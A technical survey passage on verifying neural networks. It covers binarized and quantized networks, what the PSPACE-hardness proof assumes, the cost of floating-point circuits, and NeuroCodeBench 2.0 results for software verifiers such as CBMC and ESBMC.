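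Binarized networks use one bit per value. Their weights are 1 or −1, and they replace the ReLU with the sign function, which returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. A fully binary network translates directly into a SAT problem, so a SAT solver can replace the SMT solver. But many practical designs keep some ordinary layers. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) handles these designs by adding a sign constraint to Marabou. The constraint has two phases, one for each output, and Marabou repairs or splits it much as it does a ReLU. This avoids bit-blasting the ordinary layers, but Marabou models them in real arithmetic.

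### What PSPACE-hardness assumes

Verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger, which would make verifying quantized networks harder than verifying real-valued ones.

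The proof starts from Boolean formulas with "for every" and "there is". For example, the statement "for every p there is a q that differs from p" is true because q can be the opposite of p. A two-bit word can record a variable's value in both cases, with the first bit for p = 0 and the second for p = 1. The word for p is then 01. Since q may depend on p, its word can be any of 00, 01, 10 and 11. The specification requires the two words to differ in both bits, which they do when the word for q is 10.

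With the order reversed, the statement becomes "there is a q that differs from every p", which is false. Since q must have one value for both cases, its word can only be 00 or 11, and neither differs from 01 in both places. In the general proof, small pieces of network produce the allowed words, and a bitwise formula on the outputs checks all the cases at once.

With k "for every" variables, there are 2^k cases, so each word needs 2^k bits. The query stays short because the word length is written in binary; a length of 2¹⁰⁰ bits takes only 101 digits to write. The theorem depends on this binary encoding. If the word length is fixed at 8 or 32 bits, a proposed counterexample can be checked in polynomial time by running the network on it, so the search for counterexamples is in NP. The theorem therefore does not show that an 8-bit network is harder to verify than a real-valued one, although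 Henzinger and colleagues offer it as part of the explanation for the gap between the two kinds of tool.

The proof also uses bitwise operations on whole words in the specification. Most practical properties are combinations of linear inequalities, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their specification language can express more than such properties need. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) separates these assumptions by defining five versions of the problem, which differ in the arithmetic and in whether linear inequalities or bit-vector formulas describe the inputs and outputs. Some versions treat network size and the width of the network's numbers as independent.

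In recent research on other questions about quantized networks, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) concerns the error that quantization introduces, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) concerns attackers who flip bits in a network.

### Floating-point programs

Floating-point arithmetic makes the circuit even larger. To add two numbers with different exponents, the circuit has to shift one of them to align it with the other, add them, shift the result back into standard form and round it. The sizes of the shifts depend on the data, so each shifter is a bank of multiplexers. For the 24 significant bits of the 32-bit format, a five-stage shifter needs about 120 multiplexers, so a single addition can contain more of them than several ReLUs. A verifier also can't safely rearrange long sums into balanced trees, as it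 can in fixed point.

Manino and colleagues tested how well software verifiers handle such code. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, consists of 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Of these programs, 450 are known to be safe and 462 to contain a violation. The researchers ran eight verifiers from the 2024 software verification competition, with 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest.

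CBMC had the most correct verdicts, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that do not exist. Of these, 24 were in ReLU networks built from SAT formulas, which call no mathematical functions. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. It solved 72 of the 86 programs that contain a single small layer, but far fewer of the complete ReLU networks:

| ReLU networks | Programs | Solved by ESBMC |
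|---|---|---|
| Built from SAT formulas | 96 | 16 |
| Approximating a polynomial | 96 | 6 |
| With a limited Lipschitz constant | 108 | 16 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 0 |
| Estimating probability densities | 35 | 0 |

Violations were easier to find than to rule out. Ten of the 16 solved Lipschitz-bounded programs had layers four neurons wide, and every wider program that ESBMC solved contained a violation. Among the SAT-derived networks, safe networks took considerably longer than unsafe ones and were the first to time out as size increased. Searching over branches would produce this gap, but the arithmetic could too, because a proof also has to cover every combination of rounded values.

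Results on the smallest SAT-derived networks suggest that the number of necessary branches is not the main obstacle. ESBMC solved all 12 networks with five Boolean variables but only four of the 12 with eight. Eight variables have only 256 combinations of truth values, and over the reals each combination determines the whole network. Either the solver examined many more branches than it needed to, or the floating-point arithmetic made each branch very slow to check.

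The polynomial networks provide similar evidence. They have a single input, so over the reals a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs has at most 1,025 feasible activation patterns. Manino and colleagues established the correct answers by running the networks on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, about two billion numbers. ESBMC solved only the six simplest programs in this group, so exhaustive testing worked better for these single-input networks.

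On the SAT-derived networks, ESBMC's memory use rose with network size, then dropped sharply beyond about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues believe that ESBMC was running out of time on the larger networks during symbolic execution, before it passed a formula to the SMT solver. If so, the solver's handling of conditionals had no effect on these timeouts.

Newer versions of ESBMC have not steadily improved. Manino and colleagues ran the version from each year's competition on the same 912 programs:

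| Year | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The peak in 2022 and 2023 came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, a proof method for loops, which declared many unsafe programs safe. The developers discovered the fault through an earlier version of the benchmark, and the incorrect verdicts disappeared in 2024. The 2026 version also gave no incorrect verdicts, but it timed out on 798 programs and solved fewer than any version since 2018. Every version ran on the same ReLUs, so these differences must come from changes elsewhere in the tool.
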